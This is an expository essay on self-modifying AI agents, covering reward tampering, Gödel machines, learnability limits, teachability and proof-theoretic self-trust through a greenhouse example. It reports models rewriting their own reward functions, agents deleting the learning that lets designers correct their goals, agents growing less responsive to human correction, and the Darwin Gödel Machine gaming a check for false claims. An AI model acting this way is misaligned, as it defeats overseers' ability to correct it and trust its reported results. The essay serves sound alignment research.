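Africa and Ting gave the models control over the grade, so they did not test whether a model would find a way to tamper by itself. In an earlier experiment, described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), models trained on increasingly gameable tasks did go on to rewrite their own reward functions, but in less than 1% of cases. Africa and Ting's models also did not need to plan for reward, since the training procedure would have favoured high grades whether or not the models understood what the grades did. Africa and Ting's experiment therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Cohen and his critics.

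It also doesn't show what the models believed. A model that gives a bad summary full marks may represent the summary as good, or it may represent it as bad and have learned to output a high number anyway. In the first case the model would have a false belief, while in the second it would resemble the reward-seeker that fakes its reward and still sees the world. Both cases produce the same grades. To distinguish them, an experimenter could ask the trained model to choose between its own summary and a better one, in a format that training had never rewarded, or look for a record of the summary's quality in the model's internal states.

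## Agents that rewrite the way they learn

Africa and Ting's models could inflate their grades but couldn't change the training procedure that turned those grades into updates. An agent with access to its own code can also change how it learns. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that makes such changes only when it can prove that they will help.

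A Gödel machine acts in the world while searching for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. It tries to prove that switching to a particular new program now would give more expected utility than continuing to search, which might turn up an even better program. When the machine finds such a proof, it installs the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

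The proof guarantees an improvement only if the axioms are true. Suppose the greenhouse program has an axiom that the thermometer reading equals the air temperature. The program could then prove that deleting its calibration routine would save computing time without doing any harm. If the cap is closed, the proof is still valid but its conclusion is false, and the program has deleted the routine that might have exposed the false axiom.

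The guarantee also covers beliefs only so far as they affect utility. If utility is the reward input and the program can prove that a rewrite would let it set that input to the maximum value, the rewrite meets the proof requirement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some helpful rewrites have no proof, so a machine with a poor learning rule may be unable to prove that a better rule is an improvement. Löb's theorem adds a further obstacle when the rewrite replaces the proof system.

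### Judging a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, drop the proofs and consider an agent that simply calculates expected utility, as AIXI does. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any change at any time, and it knows which change each action makes. Whether it harms itself depends on how it calculates the value of the future:

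| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present or its future policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful edits |

Suppose the greenhouse program gets a utility of 1 for each hour in which the air is warm enough and 0 otherwise, and counts each hour 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its total utility can be at most 10. If ordinary work keeps the air warm 80% of the time, its expected total is 8. It could instead edit its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. After the edit, every heater setting would give it the same utility, and the air might be warm only 10% of the time.

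A hedonistic program values the edit at 10, because it will be fully satisfied from then on. An ignorant program values the future at 8 whether or not it makes the edit, because it assumes its behavior won't change. A realistic program counts 0.8 for the present hour and 0.9 for all later hours together, so it values the edit at 1.7 and rejects it.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Setting the utility function to 1 is always optimal for the hedonistic agent. They illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function. The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify it, so it may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent only adopts policies that are as good as its original one, judged by its original utility function. To do this, it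 must both foresee how an edit would alter its policy and evaluate the outcome with its current utility function. An agent that foresaw its altered policy but used its future utility function would still give the edit a value of 10.

The theorem assumes that the agent's predictions don't depend on its edits. The agent uses those predictions to judge every edit, so a realistic agent protects its mistaken predictions along with its goals. If the greenhouse program is confident that opening the roof vent kills the plants, it will reject an edit that would make it test the vent. Everitt and colleagues note that agents often explore by taking an occasional random action, which usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its own exploration routine. If its designers intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it may remove that learning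 too. It can also still use a delusion box, because that changes its inputs and not its code.

### Which imperfections grow

Real agents don't always find the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model of self-modification but gives the agent one of four faults. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best one, have a slightly wrong utility function, have an inaccurate model of the world, or discount the future too heavily.

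Only the fault of choosing slightly worse actions can grow through self-modification. Let γ be the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the greenhouse example, and suppose that at the start the agent's choice is within ε of the best possible expected utility. The utility that it can expect to lose from step t onwards, counted from that step, is at most

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The growth comes from discounting. Suppose a successor would run the greenhouse perfectly until hour 67 and then let it freeze forever. Discounted to hour 1, everything from hour 67 onwards is worth less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might install this successor. Measured at hour 67, the loss is the full 10. Tětek and colleagues show that losses close to the bound can occur, but the bound is for the worst case, not for typical agents. Someone who discounts the future as steeply as the agent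 wouldn't worry about such a loss, but it matters if the designers added the discount only to make planning manageable and care about hour 67 as much as hour 1.

An agent whose only fault is an inaccurate world model still chooses the best action according to that model, so it never installs a successor that it considers worse. If ε is now the largest error in the probability that the agent gives to any set of next observations, its loss is at most

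2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

This bound doesn't depend on t. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 1.65 out of 10, however many rewrites the agent has made, but an ε of 0.1 raises the bound to about 9.5.

Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's belief error never exceeds ε after any possible history. Under that assumption, they show that the error doesn't compound through self-modification, but they don't show that self-modification keeps it small. If an agent deleted its learning routine, its error could exceed ε as soon as its environment changed, and their result would no longer apply.

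### How much an agent can afford to consider

An agent can damage its ability to learn by shrinking or enlarging its hypothesis class. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study the danger of enlarging it in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if, for any tolerated error and chance of failure, some number of examples is enough to find a rule almost as good as the best in the class. The same number must be enough for every probability distribution the examples could come from.

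Whether such a number exists depends on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Say the greenhouse program predicts each evening whether frost will reach the plants, using only the outside temperature. If its rules all have the form "frost below c degrees", it can label any single evening either way by moving c. But given two evenings, it can't predict frost on the warmer one and none on the colder one, so the VC dimension is 1.

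Wang, Dorchen and Jin use a more flexible class, in which each rule predicts one outcome where a polynomial is positive and the other where it is negative. Polynomials of degree d can label any d + 1 different temperatures in every possible way. Each changes sign at most d times, so none can give alternating labels to d + 2 temperatures, and the VC dimension is d + 1. With records of 30 evenings at different temperatures, some polynomial of degree 29 would fit every record even if the outcomes were coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will work on the next evening.

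In one example, a learner that fits polynomials may raise the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility. The fit never gets worse, because every polynomial that was available before is still available. The learner may also switch optimisation methods, which changes how it searches the polynomials but not which ones are available. Each increase in degree can look like an improvement on the data at hand, while the VC dimension rises without limit.

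Wang and colleagues prove that learnability depends on the union of all the hypothesis classes that the agent's own policy for rewriting itself could lead it to adopt. The guarantee survives if and only if

VC dimension of the union ≤ K, for some finite K

If this holds, the gap between a rule's error on a sample of m examples and its true error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K/m), so halving the gap takes four times as many examples. Otherwise, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

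Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately isn't enough. A class that contains only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that could choose among all such classes to suit its data could adopt any rule.

Both halves of the theorem follow from classical results about fixed classes, which Wang and colleagues apply to the set of rules the agent can reach. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, and Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks can often fit random labels and still predict well on real data. Their claim that a self-modifying agent will lose learnability needs an extra assumption, that its utility directly rewards larger classes. Without that reward, the greenhouse program would not go beyond degree 29 with 30 records, because the fit is already perfect and the program makes only edits that increase its utility. More records could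 still lead it to raise the degree again.

Bounded capacity isn't always enough either, because learning also requires memory. The class of rules "yes for every whole number from k upwards" has a VC dimension of 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it easily. Wang and colleagues argue that a learner can no longer learn it after moving to a machine with a fixed number of memory states. Some pairs of training samples then leave the machine in the same state even though they require different values of k. A greenhouse program that cut its memory to save electricity could therefore lose the ability to learn even a very simple rule.

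### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two gates. The validation gate requires the new rule's error on data the agent didn't train on to be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest plausible gap between any allowed rule's validation error and its true error, and τ is the required improvement in true error. The capacity gate admits only classes of rules inside a reference family whose VC dimension is at most K. The designers must fix this family before anyone looks at the validation data, and they can make K larger when more training data is available.

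If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the agent can replace a rule with a validation error of 0.30 only with one whose validation error is 0.22 or less. The old rule's true error is then at least 0.27 and the new rule's is at most 0.25, so the edit lowers the true error by at least τ. Because every edit does this, an agent whose true error starts at 0.30 can accept at most ten edits if no allowed rule gets below 0.10.

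The agent can reuse the same validation data for every edit, because ε covers all the allowed rules at once. It needs new data if it has used the old data to choose K, τ or the reference family. In practice, the capacity gate is harder to build, because designers would need a computable upper limit on what a complicated program could become. Wang and colleagues leave open how to find a limit that still holds when an agent changes several of its parts together.

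### An agent that changes its own data

The theorem and the Two-Gate rule assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent that acts on its surroundings can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the greenhouse program can choose between two rules for predicting mildew. Rule A is wrong 10% of the time in dry air and 40% of the time in humid air. Rule B is wrong 5% of the time in dry air and 60% of the time in humid air. If the air is dry in 90% of the validation data, A's error is 13% and B's is 10.5%. With enough data, B passes the validation gate.

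But the program also uses its predictions to decide when to open the vent. If rule B makes it open the vent less often and the air becomes humid half the time, the error rises to 32.5%. The validation data was fresh and the comparison was fair, but the data came from the greenhouse as it was before the edit.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that data an agent collects through its own actions would require different statistical tools in the proofs, such as corrections that give more weight to situations the agent will meet more often. They expect that limiting the reachable hypothesis classes may still be useful. The corrections help only if the agent can estimate how an edit will change its data, which requires an accurate model of its own effects.

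The data can also meet the assumption and still be about the wrong thing. Readings from under a closed cap could come from one stable distribution, and the Two-Gate rule would then approve edits that made the program better at predicting those readings.

### Staying open to correction

A gardener could tell the program that its thermometer is under a cap, but this would help only if the program could still learn from being told. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent teachable if, after any series of permitted edits to itself, it can still use new information from people to revise its hypotheses and decisions. An agent can keep updating and still lose this ability. In their example, a learner adjusts itself in response to both task reward and human correction, then gradually lowers the weight it gives to correction.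 Its performance keeps improving, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less.

Teachability is responsiveness to evidence that people provide. An agent can lose it by removing the concepts it needs to understand a correction, or by gaining so much capacity that it treats the correction as an exception. For example, if the gardener reports that the floor was 12 degrees on Tuesday afternoon, a program with a very flexible model might store 12 for that afternoon and change none of its other estimates.

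Wang and colleagues also hypothesize that agents may have an incentive to become less teachable, because corrections can interfere with their goals. As related evidence, they cite earlier findings that deep neural networks can lose their ability to learn from new experience over time, even if nothing in them seeks that outcome.

Their own experiment was small and used synthetic data. They trained one kind of classifier and measured the total size of its updates, which they call step mass. Training stopped at a step mass of 2.40 with a cap and continued to 5.76 without one. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely differed, at 91.7% with the cap and 91.5% without it. On data from a shifted distribution, accuracy was about 37% in both conditions. The gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 with the cap and 0.058 without it, with reported spreads of 0.034 and 0.037.

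They then gave the same limited correction to three versions of the classifier and measured how much it improved accuracy on correction data that they had held back:

| Version | Step mass | Accuracy after correction | Gain from correction | Gain per unit of parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 2.40 | 62.9% | 0.50 points ± 0.39 | 0.080 ± 0.052 |
| Just past the cap | 2.56 | 62.7% | 0.47 points ± 0.38 | 0.075 ± 0.051 |
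| Uncapped | 5.76 | 62.0% | 0.44 points ± 0.33 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

All three measures fall as training continues, as Wang and colleagues predicted. But the differences are much smaller than the spreads, and the correction improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point at best. None of the classifiers edited itself, so the experiment only compares shorter and longer training by a fixed method. Wang and colleagues call it a toy illustration, and it is weak evidence even for the narrow claim that longer training makes a classifier harder to correct.

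Their proposed test could still be useful. An auditor would give the agent a standard set of corrections before and after each edit and check whether the corrections still changed its behaviour, both in the cases they covered and in new ones. A greenhouse program could pass every test of its current forecasts and fail this one. They also recommend reserving some of the agent's capacity for corrections so that ordinary optimisation can't use it up, though they admit this would reduce performance somewhat.

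### Can an agent keep a part that cares only about accuracy?

An agent that can edit its own gates could weaken them whenever they blocked a change it stood to gain from. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the Two-Gate guarantee to cases where the gates are fixed, enforced from outside, or subject to the same restrictions as everything else. If another mechanism guards the gates, that mechanism needs guarding too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

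Abram Demski sees a deeper problem with any protected epistemic layer, a part of the agent that aims only at accurate beliefs and that the rest of the agent can't adjust to suit its goals. Such an agent chooses its actions to maximise utility but its beliefs to maximise accuracy. Demski objects that this makes it two agents with different aims. He suspects that it can't tile, meaning that it wouldn't want to pass this arrangement on to its later selves. Suppose the heating routine always supplies slightly too little heat. The greenhouse program would save more tomatoes if it believed the air was two degrees colder than it is. The part that maximises utility would lower the estimate, and the part that maximises accuracy would raise it again.

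Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied that the separation disappears in a different theory of belief. In her theory, a hypothesis may describe the world only partly, for example by specifying the temperature but not the humidity. A belief φ gives every possible environment a grade between 0 and 1, and the agent judges a policy by its worst case, allowing for the grades:

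value of a policy = 1 + the minimum, over environments, of (expected utility − grade)

Suppose there are two environments, a mild night with a grade of 1 and a cold snap with a grade of 0.6. Low heating has an expected utility of 0.9 on a mild night and 0.2 in a cold snap. The agent adds 0.4 to the cold-snap figure, because that grade is 0.4 below 1, and takes the lower of 0.9 and 0.6, so low heating has a value of 0.6. High heating has an expected utility of 0.7 in both environments and a value of 0.7, so the agent chooses it.

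Kosoy's rule for learning from evidence also depends on utility. After an observation, the agent grades each possible continuation by combining it with a reference environment, which determines what would have happened if the history had gone differently. The agent uses its utility function to choose that environment. No part of this agent aims at accuracy alone, so Demski's objection doesn't apply to it.

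Her reply shows that an agent can learn without the division that Demski criticises, but it weakens anchoring, because two such agents with the same evidence and different goals may end up with different beliefs. Good's theorem suggests that the conflict is less common than Demski's description implies, even for an agent with ordinary probabilities. Such an agent usually expects to do better with more evidence, so it would mostly leave an accuracy-seeking layer alone. The exceptions are cases such as the faulty heating routine, where a false belief makes up for another defect. If the agent can't repair the routine instead, the layer probably needs protection from outside the agent.

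### Do self-edits respond to evidence?

Researchers have built systems that rewrite themselves without proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks an agent that has failed at some tasks and usually shows a language model the record of one failure. The model proposes an improvement, and a coding agent writes it into the chosen agent's code. The system then tests the new agent on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it performs well enough.

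In this process, the underlying language model stays fixed and only its scaffold changes, meaning the tools, tests and instructions around it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that scaffold changes can still enlarge the set of edits an agent can make. For instance, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. If they are right, anyone applying the theorem of Wang and colleagues would have to count everything reachable through the scaffold, not just check whether the model had changed. They specify an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add scaffold features one at a time, but they haven't run it.

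A self-modifying agent's benchmark score could rise because its edits respond to evidence of failure, or because the system keeps random edits that happen to help. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) offers a way to separate these explanations using public logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses at random which failed task each edit should address, so edits that respond to the failure should repair that task more often than the agent's other failed tasks.

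Of 145 edits that He could test this way, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them. If the choice of task had made no difference, the expected number would have been 16.4. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test had about a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points or more, but it could have missed a small one.

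He also simulated a system that kept the agents that scored well but whose edits had an average effect of zero. The median best score in the simulations was 0.51, close to the 0.50 that the actual system reached in its main run on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. When the actual system always edited its latest working agent instead of choosing from an archive, its best score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 in 80 rounds. Selection could therefore explain the rise in the main run, although the simulations don't rule out other causes.

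The failure reports may still have been useful. The system's instructions ask for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would show no special effect on the chosen one. For example, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. He also found that edits can respond to evidence under other conditions. When small language models revised their own instructions, Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20 percentage points higher when it saw the specific failure than when it saw a different failure of the same kind. The increase for Phi-4-mini was 7 points and not statistically significant. Repairing the chosen failure didn't reliably improve results on new tasks. Improvements there were concentrated in cases where the failures had an identifiable cause that an edit could remove. Stronger models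 might respond differently.

If such a system improves mainly through selection, its link to the world depends heavily on the test that decides which agents survive. Using many copies of the agent as judges may not make that test much more reliable. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one family of models on 55 programming tasks. On 23 of the tasks, most of the agents failed, and in every round there was at least one task that all 30 failed. Agents can also exploit the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers have reported that it once gamed a check for false claims.

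## When an agent can trust the beliefs of its future self

Before the greenhouse program installs a new version of itself, it has to decide how much to trust what that version will believe. It can't decide by comparing those beliefs with its own, because the new version is meant to reach conclusions that the old one can't. People face a similar problem when they make plans that depend on their later judgement.

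### Reflection and the sure-loss argument

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agent should treat its future self as an expert. His principle, Reflection, is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

where P₀ is the agent's probability now and P₁ is its probability at some later time. If the greenhouse program were certain that tomorrow it will give Friday's frost a probability of 0.6, it should give it 0.6 today. If it expects to end up at either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances, it should be at 0.4 today.

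Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets in general terms, and the greenhouse can supply the numbers. Suppose the program thinks it tends to worry too much about frost. There is a 50% chance that tomorrow it will give Friday's frost a probability of 0.8, but today it thinks that frost would then be only 60% likely. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three bets, each of which the program considers fair at the time:

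- Today, the program sells for 60 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if there is frost on Friday. It will refund the price and cancel the ticket if its probability tomorrow isn't 0.8.
- Today, it also bets 10 cents at even odds that its probability tomorrow will be 0.8.
- Tomorrow, if its probability is 0.8, it buys the ticket back for 80 cents.

If tomorrow's probability is 0.8, the program loses 20 cents on the ticket whatever the weather, and wins 10 cents on the side bet. If tomorrow's probability is anything else, the program refunds the ticket and loses 10 cents on the side bet. It loses 10 cents overall in both cases.

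Philosophers defend Bayes' rule with almost the same set of bets they use to defend Reflection. A counterexample to Reflection therefore casts doubt on this defense of Bayes' rule too, because it suggests that bets of this kind may not show anything about rationality.

### The drug-taker and the self-modifier

David Christensen gave such a counterexample in 1991. An imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to Reflection, someone who knows this and is certain that they are about to take LSQ should already be 99% confident that they can fly, although taking the drug is no evidence that anyone can.

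Ordinary forgetting causes the same trouble. In an example from William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Under Reflection, they should be only 10% confident that they are eating spaghetti, even while they are eating it. Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller whom monks take to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace their memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains. A traveller who crosses the mountains will keep their real memories but will no longer be able to trust them, and so will end up only 50% confident of having taken the mountain road.

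Briggs shows that, under some idealising assumptions, Reflection follows from the laws of probability if the agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. LSQ violates the first condition if it raises the belief directly, and the second if it produces a false experience that would justify the belief, such as a voice from the clouds announcing that the person can fly. The spaghetti eater and the traveller both expect to end up with beliefs that differ from those Bayes' rule would give them on all their evidence.

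An agent about to rewrite itself is in the drug-taker's position, because a rewrite can violate either condition. If the program knows that tonight's edit will make it store 20 whatever the thermometer reads, Reflection requires it to be certain now that the air will be at 20 degrees tomorrow, even though the edit doesn't change the air's temperature. If the program instead plans to close the cap and forget that it did so, its learning rule will stay intact but will work from false evidence about the greenhouse air.

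Usually the agent is unsure what a rewrite will do. Briggs covers this case with a more general formula:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the probability that its evidence will support. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the heater has failed, and a new module is about to take over this estimate. There is an 80% chance that the module works, and a working module has a 10% chance of finding evidence that raises the estimate to 0.9. There is a 20% chance that a bug will set the estimate to 0.9 regardless of the evidence. The total chance of an estimate of 0.9 is 0.08 + 0.2, or 0.28, and the bug accounts for 0.2 of it. So

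D = (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

and the program should now treat a later estimate of 0.9 as grounds for a probability of only about 0.33.

D can be close to zero even if the agent has little confidence in its later judgement. If the program expects the module to make large errors but cannot predict their direction, the errors cancel in the calculation and Reflection holds, which Briggs calls a lucky coincidence.

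If Reflection has exceptions, something must be wrong with the argument from sure losses. Christensen thought that beliefs held at different times need not fit together any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because an agent whose earlier and later beliefs were as unrelated as two strangers' couldn't plan. Briggs argues instead that the bets can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. An agent that gives both frost and no frost a probability of 0.6 is incoherent, and bets at those odds would lose money in every possible world. An agent that violates Reflection only suspects that its beliefs will become incoherent, which Briggs calls self-doubt. The program's bets today could still make money, and it is certain to lose only because it will overpay for the ticket tomorrow. Briggs sees nothing wrong with self-doubt in someone who has good reason to expect a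 dose of LSQ.

Briggs's account is of limited use for self-modification because the agent judges its later self by its present conditional probabilities. Briggs describes an agnostic who is considering a PhD at a university where the staff would probably make them 90% confident that God exists. Reflection applies if the course would teach the student to notice a kind of evidence they had been bad at gathering, but not if it would ruin their standards. When it applies, their present confidence, conditional on being 90% confident later, should be 90%. But the account can't accommodate a course that gives the student good reason to question Bayes' rule itself. A program with a poor learning rule might therefore treat a repaired rule as a kind of LSQ.

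### Löb's theorem

Probabilities allow an agent to trust its successor to a degree. An agent that acts only on proofs, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, can't do this, because it needs a proof that its successor's proofs are reliable. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines it, one proof system trusts another about a statement if it can prove that the statement is true whenever the other system proves it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement:

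if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

Here T is any proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and φ is any statement. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". It has four steps:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can also verify that it has proved L, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts, T can prove φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
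3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2 gives "if T proves L, then φ". But that is L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can verify that it has proved L, and with L itself this gives φ.

The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are an example. For any finite set of these axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent, and it can also prove that it has such a proof for every finite set. If ZFC could infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof, it would prove that every finite set of its axioms is consistent. It would then prove its own consistency, because a contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't do this unless it is inconsistent.

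### Why a proof-based agent can't approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose the greenhouse program takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe for the tomatoes. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The program can prove the following:

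if the successor opens the vent, then T proves that opening the vent is safe

To approve the successor, it needs to prove something slightly different:

if the successor opens the vent, then opening the vent is safe

The missing step is "if T proves that opening the vent is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only if it already proves that opening the vent is safe. Before building a successor, the program would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, which would defeat the purpose of building a more capable one. If T had this step as an axiom for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including freezing the tomatoes. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

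Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the difficulty as one of delegation. An agent that wants general permission to let another agent act has to endorse in advance every judgement the other might make.

A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. If the program starts with T plus the axiom that T is consistent, it can, for many purposes, approve a successor that uses only T, but that successor can't approve another like itself. Starting with more axioms of this kind allows more generations, each weaker than the last, until the axioms run out.

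Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a series of agents to continue indefinitely without any agent's proof system falling below T, though each has a drawback. In one, each system in an endless series accepts the proofs of the next, provided that the system's own number in the series doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A system can check this condition for any particular number, but can't prove that it holds for all numbers. As a side effect, the first system proves that set theory is inconsistent. In the other, trust depends on an unknown number k, which falls by one with each generation. The agents can't prove how large k is, and someone outside the series can take it to be as large as they like. But it is hard to say what believing in k would mean for a real agent.

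*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. In this logic, the agent's beliefs are consistent and well supported, but the agent doesn't always know whether it knows something. Löb's theorem can then no longer be derived, which removes the obstacle. However, an agent that knows less about its own reasoning also has less information for judging a successor that reasons the same way.

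### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Another way around the problem is to replace proof with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a loophole in Tarski's theorem. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that means "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

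Christiano and colleagues assign a probability P to every sentence in a language that includes a symbol for P itself. They prove that P can satisfy the following condition for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1

If the probability P assigns to φ lies strictly between two limits, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. P therefore represents its own values to any finite precision, but not exactly.

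That small imprecision prevents the paradox. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. P can assign probability 1 to its value for G lying within any range around 0.5, however narrow, but it assigns only probability 0.5 to that value being below 0.5.

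The proof shows that such a P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. It is also more about self-knowledge than trust, because an agent could know its own probabilities very precisely and still have no reason to think they are reliable.

### Logical inductors

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described a computable but very slow algorithm that does trust its later beliefs. They were studying uncertainty about facts that logic already settles. For example, the greenhouse program may have a simulation of tomorrow's air currents that takes an hour to run. The simulation's code and inputs determine whether it will predict frost, but the program doesn't know the answer until the hour is up. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical consequence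 of what it knows.

A logical inductor gives probabilities to sentences and revises them each day as it computes longer. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The sure-loss standard would be too strict, since a bookmaker who computes faster than the agent could always win money from it. They require only that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

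One consequence is a self-trust theorem. Let Pₙ(φ) be the inductor's probability for φ on day n, let m be some later day, and let p be a threshold. Let S be a number that is 0 if Pₘ(φ) is at or below p, 1 if it is above p by some small margin, and in between for values within the margin. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, using the inductor's expectations on day n,

Eₙ( [φ] × S ) ≳ p × Eₙ( S )

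Dividing by Eₙ(S) shows that the inductor's probability for φ today, given that its probability for φ will later be above p, is at least about p. This holds because if the inductor kept pricing tickets too low relative to its own later prices, a trader could keep buying early and selling late, much as in the frost ticket story. Like the imprecision in P, the margin in S keeps out sentences such as G, which a sharp threshold would let in.

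The theorem is asymptotic. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right by an amount that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't give a day by which this shortfall must be small, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also guarantees little about outcomes whose chance, Eₙ(S), shrinks to zero.

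For a self-modifying agent, the greater limitation is that the theorem covers only a later self that is the same algorithm after more computation, not a successor with different code. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski is currently studying when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI.

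### Trust without certainty of being rational

The self-trust theorem gives a lower limit, whereas Reflection gives an exact value. Kevin Dorst arrived at a similar inequality by asking how a rational agent can doubt its own rationality. Let P now stand for the probabilities that the agent's evidence warrants, whatever they are. Someone comparing two spoons of nearly equal length may have evidence that warrants 70% confidence that the top one is longer. But people misjudge evidence, so this person should leave open that the warranted figure is 60% or 80%. In *Evidence*, Dorst calls such evidence modest.

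He argues that anyone who takes disagreement seriously needs modest evidence. Suppose a colleague looks at the same spoons and is less confident. Someone certain of what the evidence warranted would conclude that the colleague had misread it and ignore their opinion. Similarly, a greenhouse program certain that it had read its logs correctly would learn nothing from a test version that read the same logs and disagreed.

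Reflection, applied to P, rules out such doubt. In Dorst's example, either you or Imani is the expert, meaning the one who has the opinions that the evidence warrants. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it is equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, you should be 50% confident too. But Imani is 100% confident, so the expert must be you, and your probability that it is Imani should drop to zero. Dorst proves more generally that any agent that satisfies Reflection must be certain that its evidence leaves no doubt about what it warrants.

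His replacement, Trust, is

P(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

and it must continue to hold after the agent learns any further fact. If you learn that the expert is at least 50% confident in Imani, either of you could still be the expert, so you stay at 50%, as Trust allows. If you learn that the expert is at least 70% confident, the expert must be Imani, and you become certain, which Trust also allows. The inequality works because news that the warranted probability is above some level can only suggest that it is higher than expected. News that it lies within a range can suggest that it is lower than expected, which may be evidence against the claim.

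Trust still limits how far an agent's doubts about itself can diverge from its other beliefs. For instance, if an agent should be at least 90% confident that it should be at least 90% confident of a claim, then it should be at least 81% confident of that claim.

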